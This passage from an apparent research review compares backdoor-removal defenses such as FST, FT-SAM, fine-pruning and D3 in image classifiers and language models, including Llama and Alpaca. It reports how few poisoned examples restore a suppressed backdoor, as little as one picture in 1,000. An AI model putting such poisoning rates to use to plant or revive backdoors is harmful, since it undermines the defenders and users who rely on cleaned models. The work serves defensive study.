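| FST | Retraining with 1 to 35 poisoned pictures | Returned to 56–100% |
| FT-SAM | Retraining with 1 to 35 poisoned pictures | Returned to 12–100% |
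| Fine-pruning | Retraining on as few as 50 poisoned examples | Returned to a high ASR, with no clean comparison |
| Pirate answers in Llama | Clean training in normal speech | Returned |
| Alpaca training against hidden instructions | More of the same clean training | Did not return |

None of these studies retrained models on poison after a head reset alone, longer training or training on drifting data. Nor did they do so after the general-text training that removed backdoors from GPT-Neo, the SFT that weakened them in coding agents, or D3. For image classifiers, a head reset alone would probably do no better than FST, since it is a weaker defense. D3 closely resembles FST on a ResNet, but it might move the weights further. Super-fine-tuning is harder to predict because none of these studies gave it the test with one to ten pictures.

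Whether suppression is enough depends on the threat. It is enough if the weights will never change again and the only danger is the original trigger. If the defender plans more clean training, the backdoor may come back without an attacker's help, as it did in Llama and in some of the traffic-sign classifiers after a head reset. The FST result is alarming for a defender who adds outside data, because one poisoned picture in 1,000 could restore the backdoor, though the same share would barely begin to plant one in a clean model. Even perfect erasure would do little against an attacker who controls the whole retraining process, since in the experiment by Sha and colleagues it would have made the attacker train for only five more epochs.
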